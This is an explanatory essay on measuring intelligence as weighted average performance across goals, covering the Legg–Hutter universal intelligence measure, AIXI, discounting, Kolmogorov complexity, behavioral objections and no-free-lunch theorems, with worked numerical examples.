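# Should intelligence be measured as average performance across all goals?

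## What it means to average performance over goals

A goal-averaged measure of intelligence is a single score for how well an agent does across many tasks. Whoever designs the measure picks the tasks, assigns each a weight, and adds up the agent's weighted results. AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to measure people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one scale. Comparing even three familiar cases shows how hard such a scale is to build.

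A chess program can beat every human at chess but can do nothing else. A dog can't play chess, but it can follow a scent across a field and learn which household noises come before a walk. A language model can discuss both chess and dogs at length, but it has no legs or nose with which to follow a scent. The ranking of the three depends on the goal, since the dog comes last at chess but first at tracking. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) applies the same point to humans, arguing that a person who marks down a self-driving car for its chess is about as unfair as a dolphin that marks down people for their performance in the sea.

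Existing intelligence tests don't help much. An IQ score compares a person with a group of people whose average is set at 100. Machines have no stable comparison group, because some outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population changes with every advance in technology. AI researchers have mostly measured skill at particular tasks instead, such as board games and video games, but Chollet (2019) argues that this falls short of measuring intelligence.

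Legg and Hutter instead surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. Most describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most imply success at something, and so a goal. Most also stress learning and adaptation, which would be pointless if the individual knew its surroundings completely in advance. From these features they drew their own informal definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had already published nearly the same sentence in a two-page paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005).

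The definition doesn't mention mental faculties such as memory, planning or abstract reasoning. These count only to the extent that they help an agent achieve goals, so an agent that succeeds equally well by means no human has is just as intelligent. The definition doesn't mention efficiency either. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

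### Agents, environments and rewards

To turn that sentence into a number, we have to give each of its words an exact meaning. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program, a dog, or a person pressing buttons. The *environment* is whatever responds to those actions with new observations. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what has happened so far. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper on machines with limited computing time, distinguishes this rule from the program that carries it out. Legg and Hutter's definition concerns only the rule, so two machines that would act alike in every circumstance are equally intelligent, however different they are inside.

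Goals are harder to define, and it isn't even obvious which systems have them. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises an essay on defining intelligence by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, who says that a system has a goal when it is more useful to understand it in terms of its outcomes than its mechanism. By that standard, a thermostat has a goal from the point of view of the person living in the house, but may not from that of the technician repairing it.

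Legg and Hutter get around the problem by having the examiner supply the goal through rewards, as animal trainers do. The environment sends the agent a *reward*, a number that indicates how well it is doing, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as it can. What earns the reward can differ completely from one environment to the next. They chose this method because building a goal into each agent would limit it to that goal, and a dog would not understand a goal explained in words. The method has a drawback that psychologists know from testing animals. A dog that fails a puzzle may be bad at it, or may never have worked out what the puzzle was.

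Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or both will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent and the guess is its action. The fallen coins are the observation, the winnings are the reward, and the system that tosses the coins and pays the player is the environment.

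We score a policy in a game of chance by its *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads two fair coins will show. The coins show one head half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. Always guessing "one" therefore has an expected value of 50 cents a round. Always guessing "two" is worth 25 cents, and guessing equally at random among the three answers is worth about 33.

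Suppose the coins are bent, so that each lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads then come up in 64% of rounds and exactly one in 32%. The player who always guesses "one" drops to 32 cents a round, while a player who keeps a tally and switches to "two" when the evidence favors it will approach 64 cents. On fair coins, the player who keeps a tally does no better than the one who always guesses "one", and does slightly worse whenever a chance run of heads misleads it. Testing only on fair coins would therefore not show the benefit of learning from experience, which is why the definition says "wide range". But testing in several environments produces several scores, and somebody has to decide how to combine them.

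### The four choices behind every average

Suppose agent A scores 0.9 at chess and 0.2 at mazes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and agent B scores 0.6 at both.

| | Chess | Mazes | Average, equal weights | Average, chess weighted three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

B is the more intelligent agent when the goals have equal weights, but A is when chess has three quarters of the weight. The ranking reverses when chess has four sevenths of the weight, or about 57%, even though neither agent has changed.

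Besides setting weights, a designer must choose which tasks to include. If the designer leaves out mazes, A wins. If the designer instead splits mazes into three tasks (say, small, large and unlit), A and B keep their maze scores on each, and all four tasks count equally, then A's average falls to 0.375 while B's stays at 0.60. So the way a designer divides up the tasks implicitly weights them, even when the official policy is to treat every task alike.

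The ranking also depends on the scale each task uses to measure success. Suppose the maze scores are the share of mazes each agent solves within a minute. If the agents had ten minutes instead, the scores might rise to 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B. With equal weights, A would now lead on average, 0.80 to 0.70.

How agents that learn compare also depends on how their rewards are counted over time. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that. Which one did better depends on when the examiner stops counting, or on how much less a late reward is worth than an early one. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves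 this choice open on purpose, allowing either the average reward or a sum in which later rewards count for progressively less.

The last choice is how to combine the results. The usual rule is to add them up, which lets brilliance at one task offset failure at another. A designer who thinks a general intelligence shouldn't be hopeless at anything important could instead score each agent by its worst result. B would then win, 0.6 to 0.2, however much weight chess was given. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider formulas in which serious incompetence drags down the whole score. They conclude that any precise figure would be arbitrary, because for every model that yields one number, another that is about equally plausible yields a very different one.

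These choices don't affect the ranking when one agent does at least as well as another at everything. If A had scored 0.7 at mazes, it would have beaten B under any weights. The choices decide the ranking only when each agent is better than the other at some goals, as is often the case with chess programs, dogs and language models. Legg and Hutter accept that the results of ordinary intelligence tests depend on the problems in them and the weight of each, and therefore on the culture and values of the people who wrote them. They try to avoid this by basing their own weights on the theory of computation.

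### Averaging over environments, over goals, or over both

The phrase "average over goals" can describe quite different calculations, which are easier to tell apart if goals are stated without relying on reward. A *utility function* does this by giving each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Unlike a reward, it doesn't have to reach the agent as a signal, so an observer can use it to judge an agent that has never seen it.

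In the Two Coins Game, we can keep the player's goal fixed at guessing correctly and vary whether the coins are fair, slightly bent or badly bent. The average over these cases is an average over environments. Russell and Subramanian defined an agent's value this way twelve years before *Universal Intelligence* appeared. They treat the utility function as part of the designer's task, not part of the agent. They weight the agent's expected utility in each environment by the probability of meeting that environment, then sum the results.

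One can instead keep the same two fair coins and vary what the player wants. If the game pays a dollar for a *wrong* guess, the best policy is to guess "none" or "two", either of which is wrong three times in four. An average over many such payment rules is an average over goals within one environment. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) includes a calculation of this type. It takes one environment, draws many reward functions, finds the best result any agent could achieve under each from a given starting position, and averages those results. This average measures how much power the position confers, meaning the ability to achieve a range of goals. Because the calculation assumes perfect play, it doesn't measure any agent's intelligence.

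Legg and Hutter average over goals and environments at once. In their framework the reward comes from the environment, so two games with identical coins but different payment rules are two different environments. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* explicitly adopts the same convention, in which choosing an environment includes choosing a reward function. This usage misleads newcomers. Richard Ngo, who had adapted the definition for a report on AI safety, explained in a forum exchange, *Intelligence measures an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range*, that "task" accurately describes what Legg and Hutter call an environment. He added that the agent's own body is part of the environment. The agent only sends the body instructions, so stronger muscles don't make it more intelligent.

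Treating the goal as part of the environment keeps the mathematics short, but it hides the assumption that the agent seeks reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, goes further and suggests restating the whole measure in terms of utility functions. The difference between rewards and utility functions matters a great deal for an agent that already wants something other than reward.

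### A definition is not a test

Universal intelligence is defined as a weighted sum over infinitely many environments, and the weights are uncomputable, so nobody can compute an agent's score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the proposal's major downside. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests a practical test that runs the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combines the results into one value. This would estimate the true score in roughly the way a poll estimates an election result.

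Legg and Hutter defend a definition of intelligence that nobody can apply by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random when it has no significant regularity of any kind. No one can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests. But if passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them, and it would count as random.

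The psychologist Edwin Boring once defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. By that definition, a machine with special-purpose routines for number sequences and shape puzzles would be intelligent even if it could do nothing else. Distinguishing the definition of intelligence from the tests for it also helps separate the objections to each. If a test is too expensive or its questions have leaked, a better test can solve the problem. But a better test can't fix arbitrary weights in the definition, because any test that faithfully estimates the definition will reflect those weights.

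### The question and the main answers

Legg and Hutter would measure intelligence as average performance across all goals, provided that the average covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight. Chollet would measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how much skill it has. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but deny that any single number can capture it without being arbitrary.

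In her 2025 essay *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, Jessica Taylor objects to scoring every agent against one fixed goal, even if that goal is reward. She writes that it would be a mistake to call a machine whose goal is to make paperclips stupid because it produces few staples. She proposes looking at how well an agent tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, such as acquiring energy, which are useful for almost any final goal. Which of these answers people choose also affects what they mean by the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

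## The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter score an agent with one formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent's policy and μ (mu) is an environment. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. The sign Σ means that we multiply V(π, μ) by this weight for every environment in an infinite set and add up the results. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. The calculation has the same form as the average of chess and maze scores, except that there are infinitely many tasks and a rule fixes all their weights in advance.

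### Turns, histories and total reward

The environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, the agent takes an action, and the cycle repeats, producing a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂o₃r₃… The agent has a finite list of possible actions, such as left, right, up and down. The environment has a finite list of possible observations and rewards, and every reward is a fraction between 0 and 1.

A policy assigns a probability to each possible next action after any history. For example, the policy "always guess 'one'" gives the guess "one" a probability of 1 every time. An environment likewise assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, a player who has just guessed "two" has a 25% chance of seeing two heads and winning. Legg and Hutter allow any policy, even one that no computer could follow.

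A policy and an environment together determine the probability of each history, and V is the expected total reward under those probabilities.

If a game never ends, a good player and a poor one could both collect infinite rewards. The usual remedy is *discounting*, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with time. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it comes ten rounds from now and just over 0.004 if it comes after a hundred.

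But the ranking of agents still depends on how much late rewards count, which the discount factor now sets. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), an early version of the proposal, describes an environment with two buttons, one that gives a point and one that gives nothing. One agent always presses at random. Another presses the wrong button for 100 rounds, the right one until round 5,000, and then presses at random. If a perfect player scores 1, a discount factor of 0.95 gives the first agent 0.5 and the second about 0.006. With a factor of 0.999, the first agent still scores 0.5, but the second scores about 0.90.

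No single discount factor suits every task, because each one in effect limits how far ahead an agent plans, and some task will always need a longer view. A factor of 0.95, for example, limits planning to about 20 rounds. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter considered a discount that falls with the square of the round number, which makes an agent look further ahead as it ages. They chose a simpler approach and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

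This cap does both jobs of discounting. It keeps the total reward finite, and it lets each environment's reward schedule determine how much early success matters. The Two Coins Game exceeds the cap if it pays a dollar a round forever. It stays within the cap if it pays a cent a round and stops after 100 rounds, or if it continues forever with prizes of 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on. There is still a choice to make between early and late rewards, because some permitted environments give rewards early and others late, and their relative weights now determine how much patience counts.

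### Which environments count

The sum covers every *computable* environment that obeys the cap. An environment is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities as precisely as we like. Without this restriction, most environments would have no finite description, and no computer could simulate them. Most would also have too little structure for an agent to learn anything.

Computable environments can still behave randomly, because the definition only requires a program that computes the probability of each outcome. A very short program can assign each coin toss a 50% chance of heads, even though no short program predicts a particular run of tosses. In response to the worry that the real universe might not be computable, Legg and Hutter point out that no known physical law is uncomputable, including those of quantum theory. They think that even if someone discovered an uncomputable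 law, a computable approximation would still be accurate in a huge range of situations.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't be weighted equally, because equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity. The weights therefore have to shrink along the list, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. Whatever order the designer chooses, some finite group of environments will have 99% of the total weight. Legg and Hutter give more complex environments less weight, on the grounds that an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations.

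### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. That length depends on the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs the program.

A string of a trillion 0s has very low complexity, because a tiny program can print 0 a trillion times in a loop. A trillion coin tosses will almost certainly produce a string with a complexity of about a trillion bits, since any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole string. We can show this by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits. The binary digits of the square root of 2 look random but have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them.

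To apply this to environments, Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments and define the complexity of each as the complexity of its number in binary. Roughly, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment's rules.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) is the chance of producing that shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. For a ten-bit program, the chance is one in 1,024. On the kind of reference machine Legg and Hutter use, no valid program is the beginning of another, so these chances can't add up to more than 1. Since V can't exceed 1, Υ lies between 0 and 1.

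Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 12 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/4,096. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.0625. An agent that earned nothing in the simplest environment and the maximum of 1 in each of the others would score 0.0315, about half as much.

### Ranking some simple agents

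Legg and Hutter check whether the formula ranks agents sensibly by applying it to a series of them. The first acts at random. Some environments give high rewards whatever an agent does, but the random agent generally scores badly because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. An agent that tried to get as little reward as possible could score even lower. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that getting the lowest possible score is just as hard as getting the highest, because swapping high and low rewards turns one task into the other.

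Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also has a very low score. It earns close to the maximum in the environment that represents chess, but the rules of chess take many bits to specify. If they took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to Υ. In other environments Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial patterns.

The next agent is a simple learner. It keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. In 90% of rounds it takes the action with the highest average for the latest observation, and in the other 10% it acts at random. Legg and Hutter rank it above the random agent and Deep Blue because many environments have some pattern that such a table can capture.

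Legg and Hutter illustrate the simple learner's limits with an environment that has two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. The agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the simple learner can't discover this because it keeps no record of its last action. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can learn that down is rewarded after up, and up after down.

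That agent has a different weakness, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down in the next round for a larger one. Climbing and sliding once gives more than five times as much reward as resting for two rounds. An agent that considers only its next reward will usually rest, however long its memory. Their last simple agent maximises the sum of its next two expected rewards, so it can learn to climb.

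### Where the ranking is loose

Each agent on this ladder can do something that the one below it can't. But Legg and Hutter don't show that each agent's gains outweigh its losses across all environments, which they would need to do to show that it has a higher Υ.

Legg and Hutter write that the simple learner beats the random agent in almost all environments, but it loses in both of the environments they describe. In the alternating environment, the random agent switches half the time and collects half of the available reward. If the simple learner breaks ties at random, it collects only about 36%. Once it has earned a reward by switching to down, its table favors down, so it repeats down 95% of the time, which earns no reward. On the slide, the random agent earns about 68% of the best possible total and the simple learner about 56%, because the learner usually ends up preferring to rest.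 The learner may well make up for these losses in other environments, but these two are very simple and so have large weights.

The agent with more memory also has problems in the alternating environment. The possible reward halves every round to stay within the cap, so the first three rounds that offer a reward contain seven eighths of the total. An agent that needs those rounds to spot the pattern has only the remaining eighth left to earn. Its table also records the exact size of past rewards, and no two nonzero rewards are the same size, so after each success it faces a situation that isn't in its table. Both problems are easy to fix, by making the rewards shrink more slowly and recording only whether the agent earned anything.

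A more basic problem is that extra memory slows learning. In the Two Coins Game, the simple learner has to fill nine table entries, one for each pair of observation and guess. A table that covers two observations and two guesses has at least 81. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so the larger table divides the same experience among more entries with no benefit. Legg and Hutter correctly say that the agent with more memory can adapt to any regularity that the simple learner can, but it may take longer.

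Leike and Hutter prove that for any two policies that behave differently, some computable environment favors the first and another favors the second. They construct such an environment by finding the first point at which the policies choose different actions and rewarding only the action that one of them takes. The order of the agents in Legg and Hutter's ranking therefore depends on the weights, and on the reference machine that sets them. The agents plausibly do come in the order Legg and Hutter give, at least if rewards shrink slowly enough for learning to be worthwhile, but nobody has calculated the sum that would settle this, and their argument relies on intuition about it.

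Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually hard to say which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They don't know where humans would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning algorithms might score almost as high as people.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

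AIXI, an agent Hutter first described in 2000, scores highest on this measure. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with the same weights as in the formula for Υ. After each observation and reward, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the environments that made this result likely and lower the others. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and results, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because trying something unfamiliar has a high expected reward whenever the knowledge gained is likely to increase later rewards.

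Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves a result that explains why AIXI has the highest Υ. An agent's Υ is the reward it can expect when it is placed in an environment drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and isn't told which one it is in. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes this expected reward, so no agent can have a higher Υ, provided that AIXI and Υ use the same reference machine. AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to fit AIXI.

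Although AIXI ranks first, it may never learn to play perfectly in some environments. Leike presents Laurent Orseau's result that an agent of this type can decide its current strategy is good enough and stop exploring, so it never finds a better option that opens up later. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding an exploration rule, such as occasionally committing to one candidate environment picked at random, can reduce the problem.

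Nobody can build AIXI, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general. To be sure we have the shortest program for a string, we would have to rule out every shorter one. We can run them all, but some will still be running after a year and might yet print the string. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will ever stop. We can therefore show that a string's complexity is at most some number by finding a program of that length that prints it, but we can't in general show that the complexity is no lower.

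Υ can't be computed because every weight in the sum depends on K, which can't be computed either. AIXI has the same problem and would also have to evaluate all possible futures. Leike shows that AIXI can't be computed even by a procedure that may revise its answer any finite number of times before settling on the right one. Such a procedure can compute agents that score as close to AIXI as we like, but it never indicates when it has finished revising.

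### Look-up tables and the Chinese room

Υ depends only on what an agent does, and philosophers had objected to behavioral tests of intelligence long before Legg and Hutter proposed the measure. In 1981 Ned Block attacked the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. He imagined a machine, now often called Blockhead, that passes by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It would converse like a person, but looking up replies doesn't seem intelligent.

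Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how the agent works. An agent with a very high Υ can succeed in a huge range of environments, and they set out to measure that ability. They accept that the table would be too large to build.

Leike and Hutter show that a table listing AIXI's action after every possible history in the first *k* rounds can score as close as we like to the maximum if *k* is large enough, so the objection can't be answered by arguing that a table would score badly. Their proof uses discounting, but the cap on total reward gives the same result. AIXI's expected reward is finite, so nearly all of it arrives by some finite round, and an agent that copies AIXI until then earns nearly all of it too.

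After round *k*, this agent could repeat a single action forever, whatever it observes, and its score might still be only a billionth below AIXI's. The difference in behavior would matter much more to anyone who planned to use the agent after round *k* than its small effect on Υ suggests. So even someone who agrees that only behavior matters has a reason to doubt the measure.

Block's machine is also a serious problem for any practical test, because a table that covers only the tested environments would get a perfect score while having a very low Υ. Legg and Hutter mention David Dowe's proposal that a machine taking the Turing test also be required to have a compressed representation of its subject, which would exclude look-up tables. Someone who defines intelligence purely by behavior can still welcome this requirement, because how a machine works is good evidence of what it would do in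 untested situations.

In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle argues that nothing in it does. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects what a system does, Υ already takes it into account, because Υ covers performance in every well-defined environment. If understanding has no such effect, they argue, it has no practical importance for their goal of building powerful and flexible machines. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist.

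A purely behavioral measure is consistent with both replies, because it isn't meant to distinguish between agents that act alike. But Υ then measures only capability, which is enough for someone who wants to know what a machine could do. The reply leaves open Searle's question of whether the machine understands anything. Readers who think "intelligence" includes understanding will conclude that Legg and Hutter have defined something else, and nothing in the formula refutes that conclusion.

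### Later versions

Leike and Hutter's 2015 version allows any positive weights that sum to no more than 1, and brings back explicit discounting in place of the cap. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, starts from the original formula but calls it "practically uncomputable". It instead uses a finite list of tasks, each with a difficulty weight and a score from 0 to 1. This makes the measure easy to calculate, but someone must again choose the tasks and weights by hand, which Legg and Hutter had wanted to avoid.

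*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects giving simpler ones more weight.

Legg and Hutter returned to the measure with twelve co-authors in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a long report on what might follow human-level AI. The report describes the score as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones, and refers readers to a 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt for the full theory. It places AIXI at the far end of a continuum of intelligence that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence.

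They also argue that a fair comparison would set AIXI against the whole procedure for training a language model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no experience. A model that has already finished training should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. The specialised system may still score higher on a narrow set of benchmarks, but AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the set of tasks grows broader.

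Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score is "not literal", and suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest. Under their working definitions, a system is human-level if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligent if it outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. In 2007, Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that didn't depend on comparison with any group. The 2026 report keeps that scale as theoretical background but defines its levels by comparison with people.

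## Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorems

The simplest way to avoid favoring some tasks over others is to weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter couldn't do this because their list of environments is infinite, but a designer with a finite list can. However, when the list contains every possible task of some kind, equal weights tend to give every agent the same score. Mathematicians call such results *no-free-lunch theorems*, and some critics think they rule out a universal measure of intelligence.

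### Predicting three bits

Suppose an agent has to predict a string of three bits. It guesses each bit in turn, sees the answer, and gets a point if it was right. One agent always guesses the last bit it saw, and another always guesses the opposite. Both guess 0 for the first bit.

| String | Score of "repeat the last bit" | Score of "predict the opposite" | Unequal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
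| 001 | 2 | 2 | 1/12 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 | 1/12 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1/12 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 | 1/12 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1/12 |
| 111 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average, equal weights | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| Average, unequal weights | 1.83 | 1.17 | |

With equal weights, every other agent also averages 1.5, whether it guesses at random or follows an elaborate rule. Whatever bits an agent has seen so far, half of the strings that begin with those bits continue with 0 and half with 1. The agent therefore can't use earlier bits to predict the next one, and every guess has an even chance of being right.

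The table gives extra weight to 000 and 111, the two strings in which the bit never changes, so the agent that repeats the last bit has the higher average. If we move the extra weight to 010 and 101, the averages swap, and the agent that predicts the opposite of the last bit scores 1.83 against 1.17.

### Wolpert and Macready's theorem

The best-known theorem of this type concerns search. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers an algorithm that looks for a good item in a finite set, such as a short route in a list of possible routes. A problem is a function *f* that assigns each item a value from a finite list, so with three items and two possible values there are eight problems. At each step, the algorithm uses the items and values it has seen so far to pick an item it hasn't tried, then evaluates that item.

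Let *d* be any sequence of *m* values. For any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every possible problem *f*, counted equally. P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm *a* finds exactly the values in *d*, in that order, in its first *m* picks on problem *f*. It follows that the two algorithms have the same average performance, however we score the values they find.

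The theorem guarantees more than equal averages. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, states that the number of problems on which *a* gets any particular score equals the number on which *b* gets it. The same is true of the two agents in the table, which each score 3 once, 2 three times, 1 three times and 0 once.

Wolpert and Macready illustrate the result with hill climbing, a method that looks for the highest point by repeatedly moving to a higher neighbor. Averaged over all possible problems, it is no better at finding high points than hill descending, which moves to lower neighbors. This is because the values in most of these problems have no pattern, so a point's height doesn't help predict the height of its neighbors.

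The theorem depends on several conditions. Trying the same item twice doesn't affect an algorithm's score, because only new items count. The score can depend on the values the algorithm finds but not on how long it takes to run. The sets of items and values must also be finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that, apart from a few extreme cases, there are no such theorems for functions on the real numbers. Wolpert and Macready regard this restriction as harmless, because a digital computer represents every number with a fixed number of bits.

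### Unequal weights don't always break the tie

The remaining condition, that every problem has the same weight, is sufficient for a tie but not necessary. Igel and Toussaint prove that all search algorithms tie exactly when any two problems that contain the same values in a different arrangement have the same weight.

Suppose each three-bit string represents a row of boxes, where 1 is a box with a prize and 0 is an empty box. An agent wants to find a prize in as few tries as possible. Under the unequal weights in the table, every order of opening the boxes is equally good, because 001, 010 and 100 all have the same weight, and so do 011, 101 and 110. Finding a prize in one box raises the chance of a prize in each of the other two by the same amount. This helps the agent guess what is in the next box, but not choose which box to open. All searchers therefore perform equally well under these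 weights, even though the two predictors did not.

Igel and Toussaint also show that ties are rare. The eight three-box problems can form 255 test sets, and only 15 of these produce a tie when every problem in the set has equal weight. With four boxes, only 31 of 65,535 sets do. Realistic assumptions also tend to break the tie. For example, if neighboring items never differ by the largest possible amount, some arrangements of the values can't occur, and a good algorithm can exploit this.

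But an algorithm's designer has to know which assumption to make. Wolpert and Macready point out that the mere existence of structure doesn't favor any algorithm, because all algorithms tie again when we average over every possible kind of structure. Suppose we know that either the constant strings or the alternating strings have extra weight, but have no idea which. The agent that repeats the last bit can then expect the average of 1.83 and 1.17, which is 1.5 again.

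### A no-free-lunch result for intelligence measures

Legg and Hutter's agents act in an environment and collect rewards, so a theorem about search doesn't automatically apply to them. Hibbard (2008) proves a version for such agents in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. He replaces the infinite class of computable environments with finite state machines. Each action moves the machine to a new state and produces an observation and a reward. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight. If no machine can ever return to a state it has left, every agent's measured intelligence equals the average of the possible rewards. For example, if the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, every agent scores 0.5.

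A game with two buttons and two rounds shows why. Pressing left in the first round leads to one state and pressing right leads to another. Each state has two buttons of its own, so there are six possible button presses in all. If each press can give a reward of 0 or 1, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible environments.

For any one of the six presses, such as pressing right after having pressed left, we can match each environment in which the press gives 1 point with an otherwise identical environment in which it gives 0. An agent can't tell which of the two it is in until it makes the press, so it behaves the same way in both up to that point. It is therefore equally likely to make the press in either one. The same holds for the other five presses, so every agent averages half a point a round. Hibbard's full proof uses this matching for machines of any size and also lets the connections between states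 vary.

The argument fails if the machine can return to an earlier state. Suppose it has only one state, and each button gives the same reward, either 0 or 1 point, in both rounds. There are four environments: neither button gives a point, only left does, only right does, or both do. An agent that always presses left averages 1 point over the two rounds. An agent that starts with left and switches only if it gets no point averages 1.25. One that starts with left and switches only if it gets a point averages 0.75. Here the first reward gives information about the second round, and an agent that uses it well scores higher even though all four environments have the same weight.

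Equal weights can therefore reward learning if the designer has already limited the list to environments that repeat themselves. The four environments leave out every case in which a button's payment changes between rounds, which in effect gives those cases zero weight.

Hibbard thinks the physical universe meets the no-repeat condition, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from ever returning to exactly the same state. People can still learn because they recognize new situations as similar to earlier ones. Similarity doesn't help in Hibbard's equally weighted set of machines, because what happened in one state has no bearing on what happens in another. He concludes that a useful measure of intelligence must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

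### The objection to universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter attribute to Bruce Edmonds the argument that the no-free-lunch theorem makes a universal definition of intelligence impossible. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A universal measure has to cover every possible problem.
2. It has to count all problems equally, or it would just reflect its designer's preferences.
3. All agents have the same average performance over all possible problems, counted equally.
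4. A measure that gives every agent the same score doesn't measure anything.

Legg and Hutter reject the second step. Their weights are very far from equal, so the theorem doesn't apply. They also limit the first step to computable environments, and the third step needs the conditions already described, but whether the argument succeeds depends on equal weighting.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) discusses a similar objection. Intelligence is supposed to mean doing better than average on unfamiliar problems, but the theorem seems to imply that no algorithm can do this. Pfister and Jud answer that intelligence is useful only in worlds with some regularity. In a completely random world there would be nothing to learn, so an intelligent agent would have no advantage over a stupid one. An algorithm can therefore be better than others at the problems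 that arise in regular worlds and worse at the rest, as the theorem requires.

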